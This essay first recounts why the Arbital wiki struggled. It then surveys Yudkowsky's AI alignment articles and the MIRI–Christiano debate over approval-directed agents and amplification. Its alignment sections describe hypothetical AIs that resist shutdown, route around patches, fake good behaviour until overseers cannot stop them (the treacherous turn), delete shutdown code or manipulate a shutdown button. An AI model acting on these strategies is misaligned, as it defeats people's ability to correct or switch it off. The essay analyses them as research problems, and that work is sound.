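The most informed answer came from an early user and former administrator of Czech Wikipedia. He said that a dedicated group of volunteers had written most of the encyclopedia, and that their ranks, social rewards and chance of gaining power mattered much more than letting anyone edit. Andreev agreed overall, but replied that Bruylant had worked on this side of Arbital part-time. Volunteers will write explanations without pay for years in a community that rewards them. Arbital's community was a dozen people and a chat channel, so the comparison suggests that its problem was not simply the lack of pay.

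A critic argued that the company could have saved years by asking people beforehand whether they would write. Asking would have taken little effort, but I doubt the answers would have been decisive, since the person who preferred Math StackExchange admitted to feeling some pressure in 2016 to sound enthusiastic. Requesting a finished page before building software to display it would have been a better test.

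### Built for Yudkowsky

Andreev also blamed the way he and Yudkowsky chose features, and used to joke that they would end up with a website that only one person in the world could use. Building a product for a single user can work if that person uses it constantly and resembles later users. Yudkowsky met neither condition. He didn't use many of the features he asked for, and few people, except perhaps college textbook writers, write explanations as long and complex as his.

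The team had the most trouble with the reading paths. They revised the system repeatedly because Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied, trying to get it exactly right for about 30 pages. More pages by more authors would have settled many of the arguments about how it should work.

Yudkowsky disagreed about the cause. He said in the comments that his design had from the start included a way to reward writers, but the project ran out of time before anyone built it. He added that he had never thought the existing versions were ready to attract lots of users, and had told the team so. Commenters asked him to describe the unbuilt feature. Without a description, outsiders can't judge whether it would have worked.

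His reply fits the order of the plan. Explanations came first and karma last, so Arbital needed volunteers most when it had least to offer them. Andreev and Yudkowsky therefore agree that writers had too little reason to contribute, but differ on whether to finish the design or find users for what already existed. In his comments, Andreev estimated that perhaps 15% of Yudkowsky's design was finished after about a year and a half of following it directly. At that rate, the whole design would have taken about ten years. Andreev was the only programmer for most of that time, so a larger team would have been faster, but $300,000 couldn't have paid for many more people.

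While Yudkowsky was in charge, work was slow because the others waited for his decisions. When the three of them took over and shared the leadership, they debated what to build down to small details, which slowed the work again. Andreev concluded that every area of a company needs one person who is responsible for it. These debates probably delayed the work by months, but they don't explain why so few people wrote mathematics, which was already true when Yudkowsky was making the decisions.

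### Users within reach

Andreev later thought that he could have pushed to move IAFF to Arbital. He called its members "very reachable users", which was accurate because both projects had close ties to MIRI. The move could also have given Arbital the writers it needed and IAFF the developer time it lacked. IAFF's researchers would have used the comments and mathematical notation every week and told Andreev what was wrong with them. They wouldn't have solved the shortage of explanations for beginners, because they had set up their own forum partly to avoid writing such explanations.

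Another commenter felt that Arbital hadn't seemed to care about attracting readers. He had searched Google for LessWrong pages that linked to Arbital, excluding the wiki, and found none on either the old site or the new one. This is weak evidence because a search engine lists only the links it has indexed, and the search missed at least one. Another user replied with a LessWrong post of his own that linked to Arbital. The search also couldn't cover Facebook, where Yudkowsky had promoted the site.

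The user who corrected him still agreed with the complaint. This user admired Yudkowsky's writing on Arbital but had found it only by accident, after somebody mentioned it on IAFF.

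## Yudkowsky's alignment articles on Arbital, 2015 to 2017

This user had come across a set of articles about AI alignment, written mostly by Yudkowsky. He and Andreev had wanted Arbital mainly for these articles.

The top article, *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), defines the subject as how to develop advanced machine intelligence so that running it has good results in the real world. Yudkowsky compared an AI to a rocket that somebody has to point in a direction. He disliked the name "control problem" because it suggests a rocket that already points the wrong way. He also thought "AI safety" understated the job, since engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up.

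Yudkowsky also drafted an outline of the field, which he marked as a comment in the article's source. It lists 42 topics under nine headings, including six open problems and four that he considered partially solved. Several of the articles on these topics are thousands of words long, and they rely on each other's terms. *Orthogonality Thesis*, for example, has a "child" article on the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the Alignment Forum's copy, the child is also the parent's prerequisite, so readers are supposed to read it first.

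Yudkowsky's short article *Shutdown problem* (2016) follows the usual pattern. It defines the shutdown-button problem from MIRI's agenda, then gives the example of an AI that fetches coffee. The AI can't fetch coffee while it is off, so even this goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Yudkowsky then divides the open problem into two parts. The first is to write a goal that means "suspend yourself", without loopholes such as leaving a hidden copy to carry on the old work. The second is to combine this goal with the AI's ordinary one without giving the AI a motive to interfere with the button. The article ends with links to six others.

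### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The Orthogonality Thesis holds that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, and would remember to grow food in the meantime. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could work out the same things.

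The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that some possible design yields an agent that wants paperclips. Under the strong form, the agent also needn't be twisted or inefficient, because wanting paperclips makes its thinking no harder than being paid to make them would. The thesis doesn't cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which nobody could do however much they were paid.

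Yudkowsky gives a series of arguments, starting with the weakest. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, a claim that no mind has some property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be false. A better argument is that goals tend to be stable. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he expects that taking it would lead to more deaths. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become kind, because it expects that this would lead to fewer paperclips.

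The hardest argument for critics to answer relies on mathematical designs for agents that accept any goal. By early 2017 these included agents that could reason about themselves and keep their goals, although the computing time they needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. A critic who thinks every AI must end up kind would have to claim that researchers can make these designs efficient when the goal is kindness, but never when the goal is making paperclips.

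Geraschenko (2016), one of the MathOverflow founders who had advised IAFF, objected in a comment that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they rely on it, and worried that they might not notice the switch. He thought one could argue just as well from the huge number of possible minds that some powerful mind has circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders of the thesis exclude such minds, and he suspected that a better understanding of intelligence would rule out other goals as well. He compared the argument to saying that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers.

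A defender answered that the arguments from stability onwards don't work for circular preferences. Geraschenko replied that an agent may try to keep its goals but be unable to become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. Paul Christiano also thought the 99% confidence some readers had registered was far too high.

People still raise the first half of Geraschenko's objection. In the discussion of *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, a LessWrong commenter accepts that an AI *can* have any goal but argues that this doesn't show how likely a bad goal is. The commenter is right, so the orthogonality thesis is useful mainly against people who expect intelligence to lead to good values.

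*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* begins with a quotation from Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard education as a way to make people morally better. I don't find this persuasive, because the people whom education improves already care about others to some extent, and the thesis covers minds that may not care about others at all.

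Yudkowsky's argument from possible goals to danger needs a second claim, that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means. In Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, he imagines visitors to a distant planet finding giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. They would guess that somebody had built the structure, even without knowing what it was for, because transporting matter and energy efficiently helps with almost any purpose. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants diamonds would both have reasons to acquire resources, resist changes to their goals and avoid shutdown. Neither needs a separate drive to do these things, just as people on a plane didn't need to enjoy buying tickets in order to buy them.

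A strategy can help with many goals without being the best way to achieve them. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco will get you there, but paying someone else $400 is better. Yudkowsky uses this point to argue against the hope that a paperclip maximizer would trade with people and respect their property. Trading might produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but turning people into paperclip-making machinery might produce even more.

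He also proposes a rough definition, under which a strategy is convergent if at least 90% of a set of goals seem to call for it. The set contains every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language that could serve as a workable goal. Yudkowsky relies on intuition rather than measurement to judge whether a strategy would reach 90%. He acknowledges that developers don't choose goals by picking short programs at random, and says that convergence describes the default among possible designs and doesn't predict what any particular laboratory will build.

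### Patches and tests

In the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky explains why developers who see an AI do something harmful could fail to fix the problem by simply forbidding it. If an AI thinks plan X is best and its programmers penalize X, its next best plan may be whatever is most like X without triggering the penalty.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it does useful chores, but as it gets smarter it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, so it switches to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't on their list. When they forbid it to drug anyone, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign for heroin. It seems well behaved after each patch. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its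 will, and it then thinks of another way around the restrictions.

This requires an AI that chooses plans by their results, in a world too complicated for its programmers to list every close substitute. In tic-tac-toe, they could forbid the center square and be certain that no other move amounted to playing there. Their account of what they want must also be incomplete. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching it.

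Christiano replied that sensible developers wouldn't build an AI that maximizes a simple goal subject to makeshift penalties. Another possible answer is to let the AI learn what its programmers object to. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, which also appeared on IAFF, contrasts restrictions people program with patches an AI learns. Yudkowsky had doubted that a set of labeled examples would help much, because a phrase like "low-value" sums up an enormous amount of detail about what people care about. But how many examples an AI would need is an empirical question, and he offers no measurements. He would rather have an AI choose among kinds of plan people have approved than among everything they haven't yet forbidden.

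Developers might also test AIs while they are weak and keep only the ones that behave well. In Arbital's *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from one barrel to find out what is in another. You can learn something about the second barrel if the two are similar, but you have no statistical guarantee.

Yudkowsky compares what the programmers expect with what the AI expects to distinguish two ways a test can mislead. In the table, "good" means better by human values than never running the AI, and "bad" means worse.

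| Problem | Programmers' expectation early on | AI's expectation early on | AI's expectation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More options | Good | Good | Bad |
| Treacherous turn | Good | Bad | Bad |

Suppose an AI wants to produce smiles. In the first row, it can do this only by being helpful while it is weak, but once it has more options, it might stretch people's mouths with steel fingers or fill whole galaxies with microscopic smiley faces. In the second row, Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the AI realizes early that its programmers would object, so it behaves as they expect until they can no longer stop it.

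In a third group of failures, which Yudkowsky calls "revving into the red", extra computing power makes some part of the AI behave strangely. For example, processes inside it might start planning for themselves and try to take control of the whole system.

The philosopher John Danaher was alarmed by the treacherous turn because it seemed to mean that no amount of empirical evidence could rule one out. Yudkowsky answered with a story about a con man. Someone is supposed to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let him steal ten billion from you if he is a con man. On Tuesday you test him by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. Both an honest man and a con man would hand them over, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1 and you learn almost nothing.

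Danaher later compared this kind of suspicion to the view that malaria might secretly serve the purposes of a benevolent God. Yudkowsky thought the cases were very different, because it is obvious why a con man would have a warm handshake, while the link between malaria and a good purpose is strained. He also allowed that developers could get other evidence by logging an AI's thoughts in a way that catches its first intention to hide them.

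The con man example is a good answer when an AI understands the test and has something to hide. An AI too weak to plan a deception can't be faking, so tests do provide evidence about how it behaves now. They don't solve the problem in the first row, because its preferences may lead it to behave differently once it has more options.

### A shutdown button

In MIRI's paper on corrigibility, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong analyzed utility functions meant to make an AI leave its shutdown button alone. Armstrong had made the first attempt at one several years earlier, in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it misbehaved. The AI would have a motive to take control of the explosives or the person, and Armstrong wanted to remove that motive.

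Arbital's *Utility indifference* covers, in mathematical notation, several attempts to make an AI indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. To illustrate the problem with numbers, suppose an AI expects 100 points from its best ordinary plan and 10 points from shutting down properly after somebody presses the button. Each extra percentage point of risk that someone will press it lowers the AI's expected score by 0.9 points, so the AI has a reason to keep people away from the button. If its programmers make shutdown worth 200 points instead, it has a reason to press the button itself or provoke them into pressing it.

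Armstrong's solution was to add an offset, θ, to the shutdown score. Using U_X for the ordinary score and U_Y for the shutdown score, the formula is

θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

where "max E" is the highest score the AI can expect to achieve. Here θ is 100 − 10 = 90. A press is now worth 10 + 90 = 100 points, the same as no press, so the AI has no reason to influence the button.

Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found a flaw in this. Suppose the AI can delete its shutdown code, and that pressing the shutdown button would then lead to a disaster worth −1,000 points on the shutdown score. The new offset is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, which brings the total back to 100. The AI therefore loses nothing by deleting the code, and will do so for the slightest gain elsewhere. If it instead judges the future by today's offset of 90, it will object to the choices its future self would make using a different offset,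 which gives it a reason to modify itself.

*What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* contains a different objection. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for curing cancer, and also 10 points if somebody blows up the AI. It expects 8 points from working on the cure, but it would have a 90% chance of frightening people into destroying it, which is worth 9 points. This would be a serious problem if the compensation were always 10, but Armstrong's offset would give the AI only the 8 points it could have expected from working, so it would gain nothing by frightening anyone.

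Another proposal has the AI plan as if the chance of a press were always 25%, so that it sees no benefit in changing the real chance. But it may then treat the button as a kind of magic. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Since it reasons as if a press had a 25% chance, it behaves as if it has cut the chance of a collision to 25%. It could "improve" a lottery ticket in the same way, by committing to press the button if the ticket loses, which seems to give it a 75% chance of winning. (Yudkowsky calls such a button an "improbability drive", which presumably explains the title of Fallenstein's early IAFF post.)

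Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, and Jessica Taylor suggested looking for a plan that makes the assumed chance of a press correct. The asteroid defeats the simplest version of this too:

- If the AI assumes a 10% chance, it will commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, which makes the real chance 99%.
- If it assumes 99%, it will commit to pressing the button if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 1%.
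- At 1% it returns to the first plan, so it never settles.

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal was more careful. It had the AI disregard anything that might cause the button to be pressed, so that the AI would see no point in linking the button to the asteroid. Yudkowsky suspected that an AI reasoning this way would treat the real world as extremely improbable, because it could no longer take into account real connections between the button and everything else.

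Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with simpler programs. A Q-learner is a program that learns by trial and error how much each situation is worth, assuming it will always take the best action next. Interruptions don't lower its estimate of a situation's worth, so it doesn't learn to avoid them. Press reports treated this result as a general off switch for AI. Yudkowsky objected that a Q-learner accepts interruption only because it can't represent it, and that a general intelligence probably wouldn't have this limitation.

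A reader made a broader criticism under the article, arguing that the original hope was for corrigibility to follow from some sort of intellectual humility, which utility indifference has nothing to do with. The reader thought utility indifference treated a symptom, and that mainstream AI researchers would be more open to work on humility itself. This is a fair criticism of how the article presents the research, but treating the symptom would still be very useful if the symptom is that nobody can switch off a dangerous machine.

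Later writers have also found the problem hard. *The Shutdown Problem*, an EA Forum essay, uses theorems by Soares and his co-authors, along with new ones, to state the difficulty precisely. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains it intuitively. People want an AI that spends resources on its work but never on making a press of the shutdown button more or less likely. This pattern suggests that the AI's preferences have gaps, but an agent that maximizes expected utility must be able to rank every option.

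*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes an AI that wants to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that people remove after it finishes its tasks. One claimed advantage is that shutdown is easier to define than most goals. But Yudkowsky warns in his short article on the shutdown problem that an AI that wants to be absolutely sure of staying off might first seize all the matter in the universe.

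### Limited tasks and pivotal acts

Yudkowsky hoped to avoid some of these problems with a task-directed AI, which would do a particular job and then stop, instead of managing the future according to human values.

In the article on instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with a small job can still make enormous plans. His example is an AI that only has to keep one button pressed. If it has a plan that works with probability 0.999, it might raise that to 0.9999 by using up another star to power the button's defenses. An AI that maximizes the probability will therefore always try to use another star. Its makers would need to limit the time, space and effort it can use, and penalize its side effects. If these measures fail, the AI will go back to acquiring everything it can.

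"Mild optimization" means finding a good enough plan rather than searching for the most extreme one. Taylor's quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options, were an attempt to define this precisely. In his outline, Yudkowsky recommends mild optimization as a principle but treats the penalty for side effects as a still-open problem.

A limited AI also needs a task that makes it worth building. Yudkowsky used "pivotal act" for an action that would greatly improve humanity's long-term prospects, such as stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI. But a pivotal act is supposed to have very large effects, which the side-effect penalty is meant to prevent. The programmers would be making a decision for everyone else, and they would have to distinguish the large effects they want from the ones they don't, which is much like the problem they chose a limited task to avoid.

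### Efficiency and corporations

Critics of AI risk sometimes say that corporations are already superintelligent and that the world has survived them. Yudkowsky wrote a separate article about this comparison. His idea of efficiency provides one way to test it.

An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if you can't find a better way for it to achieve its goals. A modern chess program is efficient relative to a human player. If someone watching could really tell that it protects its pawns too much, she would know how to make better moves than it does. Similarly, an agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you can't tell in which direction its estimates are wrong.

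Yudkowsky uses the concept of efficiency to answer people who think a paperclip maximizer would fall behind because it lacks curiosity. If you can see that learning about electromagnetism would help it make paperclips, it can see that too.

Most corporations wouldn't pass, even those that combine the work of thousands of people. An employee can often see that a sales forecast is too optimistic, or that the firm should drop a product.

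AISafety.info, a site for beginners, reaches a similar view in *Are corporations superintelligent?* Bostrom distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any group of people today.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues the opposite. Economists routinely treat organizations as having preferences, and organizations that include their own computer systems can be very good at getting what they want. The essay also reports a conversation with Muehlhauser, who didn't count organizations as intelligences because they are less versatile than people.

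A company can have harmful aims and plenty of power without being efficient. But regulators can notice its mistakes and plan around them, which they couldn't expect to do with an AI that was efficient relative to them.

### One author and a wiki

The wiki form suited Yudkowsky's definitions. He could mention the nearest unblocked strategy as one cause of context disasters and link to its article instead of explaining it. He could also revise his terms. Edits preserved on LessWrong show that he used to call the nearest unblocked strategy problem "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor". In a note, he asked readers to suggest a better name for "context disaster".

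Comments sometimes led to improvements. After Christiano's objection about penalties, Yudkowsky promised to state when the problem arises, and the article now has a section on those conditions. Another reader pointed out that he had misused the philosophical term "moral internalism". The orthogonality article now distinguishes the usual meaning from the one he intended, presumably because of that comment. But a second editor might have noticed that an unfinished section further down still uses the term in the old way, and that the article on context disasters misspells Danaher's name three times.

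The orthogonality article is unfinished in the places a critic would look first. It lists four counterarguments, but Yudkowsky answered only one properly and left "Todo" notes for the rest. In a section on the state of the debate, he says he knows of nobody familiar with the advanced arguments who expects powerful AIs to become friendly automatically. This is weak evidence of agreement, since few people had studied those arguments closely.

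Arbital's software made disagreement awkward. Christiano wrote on Arbital that he supposed he was allowed to add counterarguments to the orthogonality article himself, but that the site didn't make this feel natural. Andreev suggested that he start with a comment. Replies to replies didn't form threads, so people had to explain whom they were answering. The articles were open to correction, but in practice corrections depended on a few patient readers and on Yudkowsky having time to make the changes.

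Newcomers also had little guidance. Yudkowsky told readers of the top article that no good introduction or survey existed and that his list of topics was out of date. A reader called Adnll asked whether to start with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or with an earlier debate about how suddenly AI would advance. The article already recommended Bostrom for beginners, but the archived page shows no reply.

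### What happened to the terms

Several of the best-known terms predate the articles. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis*, last edited in July 2025, cites a 2012 paper by Bostrom and a 2013 piece by Yudkowsky. Arbital collected such ideas in one place and set out the conditions and misunderstandings that went with them.

Citations can now give the articles a misleading date. The Social Science Research Council's online library lists Yudkowsky's *Instrumental Convergence* as a 2025 LessWrong publication because LessWrong imported the text that year. The article still includes his remark that the machine learning algorithms of 2016 seemed too weak to show the behavior it describes.

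"Corrigibility" and "the shutdown problem" became standard terms in alignment research. "Context disaster" competed with "distributional shift", which machine learning researchers already used for cases where a system receives data unlike its training data.

Yudkowsky's idea of "demons", processes that might start planning inside an AI and try to take it over, also spread under a new name. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a later paper, discussed a similar danger in terms closer to ordinary machine learning. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* imagined him thinking that somebody had finally made "demons" palatable enough to publish.

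## The disagreement between MIRI and Paul Christiano, 2014 to 2018

Christiano's comments on Yudkowsky's articles were part of a longer argument with MIRI. Christiano wanted to align the kind of AI that companies were building, in which programmers train a large system on data until it performs well. MIRI's leading researchers doubted that anyone could make such a system safe without first understanding how intelligence works. They argued about this on Medium, IAFF, Arbital, LessWrong and the MIRI blog, and often in private.

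### Approval instead of goals

Christiano published most of his proposals on AI Control, his Medium blog. *Approval directed agents*, an early one from 2014, describes an alternative to giving AI systems goals. Christiano imagines a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the moves that win.

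Arthur therefore can't do better than the weaker of himself and Hugh. Christiano thought this was less of a limit than it seems. Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs without watching them. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a second, and he can judge very small steps, such as which chess position to examine next. He can also have assistants, including other AIs, so an early Arthur could help him oversee a more capable successor.

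Christiano liked the design because he expected its failures to be mild. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly too, and Hugh will soon notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake from him.

Hugh still needs a sensible way to rate actions. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so it drives across. Hugh should rate excessive caution only slightly below the best action. If he always gives 0.995 for waiting, 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for a collapse, Arthur still expects 0.99 for crossing but now expects 0.995 for waiting, so it waits.

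Christiano's main doubt was that Arthur may have to plan its own calculations to predict Hugh's ratings well, and could acquire goals by doing so. He suggested that Arthur could choose its internal steps by approval too, but he called this problem probably the most important question for further work. MIRI's later objections focused on it.

Christiano also posted a short notice on IAFF, asking readers to comment on individual sentences at Medium and to discuss the general idea on the forum. One reader wrote on IAFF that the proposal was promising and that most of their Medium comments were more critical than their overall opinion.

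### The crater

By early 2016 Christiano's essays were also on Arbital, where Yudkowsky could comment on them. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), Christiano pointed out that most machine learning already copies people in some way. Object recognition programs copy the people who labeled their pictures, and translation programs copy human translators. If researchers could make imitation safe, their methods would apply to much of what engineers were already doing.

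Christiano called agents "act-based" if they do what the user would approve of, would tell them to do, or would want in the short term. He thought such agents could survive fairly large errors. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. It would also guess that it should ask the user what to do and shouldn't manipulate the answer, and asking would help it correct its other mistakes. He compared the right behavior to the bottom of a massive crater. Developers only have to land somewhere in the crater, because everything in it slides towards the bottom.

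Christiano claimed that corrigibility is a stable target, and MIRI had reason to doubt it. Its researchers had spent years on the shutdown button problem, and each fix seemed to give the AI a new motive to misbehave. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a program that predicts people would form general theories about them. The program might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, get the utility function slightly wrong, and kill its users because that followed from its theory.

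Christiano replied on Arbital that he wasn't impressed, because a person would see at once that this was a comically bad prediction of what people approve of. For him, the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice. Ryan Carey, the EA Forum organizer, answered that Christiano was probably right about actions people ordinarily take, but that an AI searching for the *highest-rated* action will look far outside that range, where its model of people is least reliable. This is the most useful reply in the thread because it identifies when the crater might fail.

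Yudkowsky (2015) had already raised a related problem on Arbital, about a "pseudo-genie" that runs on predictions of its operator. A defender claimed that it would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or if the genie it imitated would have failed too. Yudkowsky agreed, "so long as nothing goes wrong", but objected that the operator might answer a question differently if the machine had only simulated asking the previous 99.

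The two men also disagreed about whether evidence would settle such questions in time. Christiano thought he had a promising way to turn most of the problems into learning problems, which researchers could test on existing systems. Yudkowsky worried that toy systems might learn a concept perfectly only because the test resembled the training, and that a real test might come too late.

### A person consulting copies of themselves

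An approval-directed AI needs an overseer about as clever as itself. In January 2016 Christiano described an ideal one. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person answers questions with help from a machine that perfectly imitates what the same person would say, given access to the same machine. The person can therefore consult a copy, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". (Yudkowsky had suggested using a recursive acronym.)

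Suppose someone asks for a detailed comparison of two cars. Hugh, at the top of the tree, asks one copy of himself about running costs and another about safety. The copy working on safety asks two more copies to summarize the crash tests, reads their answers and reports to Hugh. Nobody needs long or has to understand the whole comparison.

HCH is impossible to build, because the tree is infinite and each person has to wait for the people below to finish. Christiano meant it as a standard for real systems to approximate. He considered it the best available precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also "pretty problematic".

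Nobody knew whether a tree like this could do difficult thinking. A car review is easy to split up, but a physicist may need years of study to understand a new idea, and each helper works for only an hour. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organization that worked on Christiano's ideas, reviews ways of dividing up work for a person who has only 15 minutes. It starts with the simplest method, which is to hand the person the whole task and return whatever they write. It calls its first few methods "definitely not sufficient" for harder tasks.

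### Amplification and distillation

Christiano's plan for building something like HCH goes round a loop:

1. Train a weak AI to do small tasks as a trusted person would do them.
2. Give the person many copies of this AI, and have them work on harder questions together. The group is slow but should be more capable than the person or the AI alone. This step is amplification.
3. Train a new AI to give the group's answers quickly. This step is distillation.
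4. Give the person copies of the new AI, and repeat.

Christiano offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model. Its network suggests moves, and a search looks ahead from them to find better ones. Training the network on the search results improves its suggestions, so the next search starts from better moves.

In the same way, the person and the copies in step 2 should always be a little smarter than the AI they train in step 3. Christiano wanted to start with an aligned system and keep it aligned at each small increase in ability, so that nobody would have to make a very powerful AI safe all at once.

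Yudkowsky objected that the comparison left out AlphaGo's outside standard, since the rules of Go determine who has won. He asked readers to imagine a network whose moves improve somewhat when it computes for longer, and programmers who train a second network to produce the result of that longer computation immediately. If they never check who wins, the system can only move towards whatever answer the first network would eventually have reached. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

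### The case for prosaic AI

Christiano used "prosaic AI" to mean advanced AI built from roughly the methods developers already know, without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. He argued that safety researchers are a tiny part of the field, so they are unlikely to invent a better way of building AI than everyone else. He also argued that a safe system that performs much worse than its rivals won't help if the rivals are dangerous. He concluded that safety researchers should work on prosaic AI, looking for ways to turn whatever works best into an aligned system that is equally capable.

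*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the main danger as a race in which developers give up safety to keep up with each other. Christiano set a strict standard for avoiding this, telling Yudkowsky that an aligned AI that ran ten times slower than its competitors would be "almost totally doomed".

He also expected to learn something if he failed. In his experience, a technical problem usually has either a solution or a clear reason why it can't be solved. A proof that nobody could align a certain kind of AI would give developers a strong reason not to build it. This partly explains his apparent optimism, since someone looking for a complete solution has to assume one exists until something rules it out.

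### Taylor's account

In 2017 Jessica Taylor posted an account of the disagreement to IAFF. She used "MIRI", in quotation marks, for the view that Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares more or less shared. She listed 18 intuitions behind the research plans instead of comparing the plans themselves. Both sides shared four of the intuitions, six led to MIRI's approach, and eight led to Christiano's.

MIRI and Christiano shared four intuitions about the danger of AI. Both accepted the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, expected the best way to satisfy a simple objective to be bizarre, and doubted that patches would help. Someone who read only their criticisms of each other could easily have missed how much they agreed.

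MIRI's side began with confidence in what Taylor called cognitive reductions, which explain a confusing aspect of thinking by working out which procedure would produce it. Anyone could then follow the procedure, as with Shannon's perfect chess player, and see why it leads to a particular choice. A neural network doesn't provide this kind of explanation. It might learn to guess which mathematical statements are true, but its programmers wouldn't understand logical uncertainty any better.

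Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, with no simple procedure to find. The history of AI gave this view some support, because systems that learned their own rules had often outperformed those built on researchers' descriptions of how people think.

Taylor also found a problem that both sides took seriously. Current methods work best when someone can score an answer with less than about two weeks of work, by her estimate. But people also reason well about things they can't check, such as distant galaxies, and a competitive AI would have to do the same. She thought MIRI's kind of theory might find suitable rules of reasoning that were too slow to run, which Christiano's methods could then distill into a usable system. If Christiano's approach failed, she expected it to be because designing one good AI is far easier than finding a way to align *any* AI.

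Taylor worked for MIRI, but she had checked the list of 18 intuitions with Soares and found them all at least somewhat convincing. Her account let people say which step they rejected, though it didn't end the argument. Wei Dai used it to explain why he was more pessimistic than either side. He doubted that people could work out what they really value without a lot of help, especially if other AIs were sending them manipulative messages. He also expected an aligned AI to take more resources to design, maintain and protect, because human values are complicated.

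Christiano answered that alignment would obviously require some extra resources, but it was unclear whether the increase would be 1,000% or 0.1%. He hoped that the extra amount would grow more slowly than the project. If it grew with the square root of the project's size, for example, a project of 100 units would need 10 more for alignment, or 10%, while a project of 10,000 units would need 100 more, or 1%. He admitted that he had no proof and described a possible counterexample, in which an AI models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation its model rates highest. If no aligned AI could match that search, he said, his most ambitious goal was impossible.

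### Yudkowsky's challenge

On 16 March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a long summary of his objections to amplification. MIRI published it on its blog with Christiano's replies inserted after the points they answer, so readers could finally see both sides on one page.

Yudkowsky first disputed the claim that a group of aligned helpers would itself be aligned. He compared Christiano's tree to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce sensible Chinese replies. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use the room to order the dinner they want. Similarly, he argued, kind people who each carry out one step of a huge calculation can't make its result kind if none of them knows what the calculation is for.

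Yudkowsky gave a test case in which the helpers are clever, live for one day, and begin knowing only arithmetic. By evening they can understand algebra. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no everyday analogy. He could see them doing it only by mechanically running a program they didn't understand, in which case their good intentions wouldn't influence the program.

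Christiano agreed that aligned people can run an unaligned process. He planned to combine them in ways that increase their ability without starting a harmful search for results. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can divide up thinking, and he offered to find simple tasks on which they expected different results and run the experiment. This was a better answer than another analogy, but it didn't solve Yudkowsky's test case.

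### Errors in a tree of 1,111 people

Small mistakes could also add up in such a tree. Suppose each person asks ten helpers, and the tree stops three levels below the person at the top. It contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. If each of them independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, they will make about 11 mistakes on average. If any single mistake ruins the final answer, the tree succeeds only when nobody makes one, and the chance of that is 0.99^1,111, or about 0.0014%.

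Several people could do each step separately and pass on the majority's answer:

| People per step | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that all 1,111 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0014% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

Having five people vote on each step is enough, so random mistakes needn't ruin the result. However, the table's figures depend on people making mistakes independently. Copies of one person will probably share the same blind spots, and a vote can't correct a mistake that all five make.

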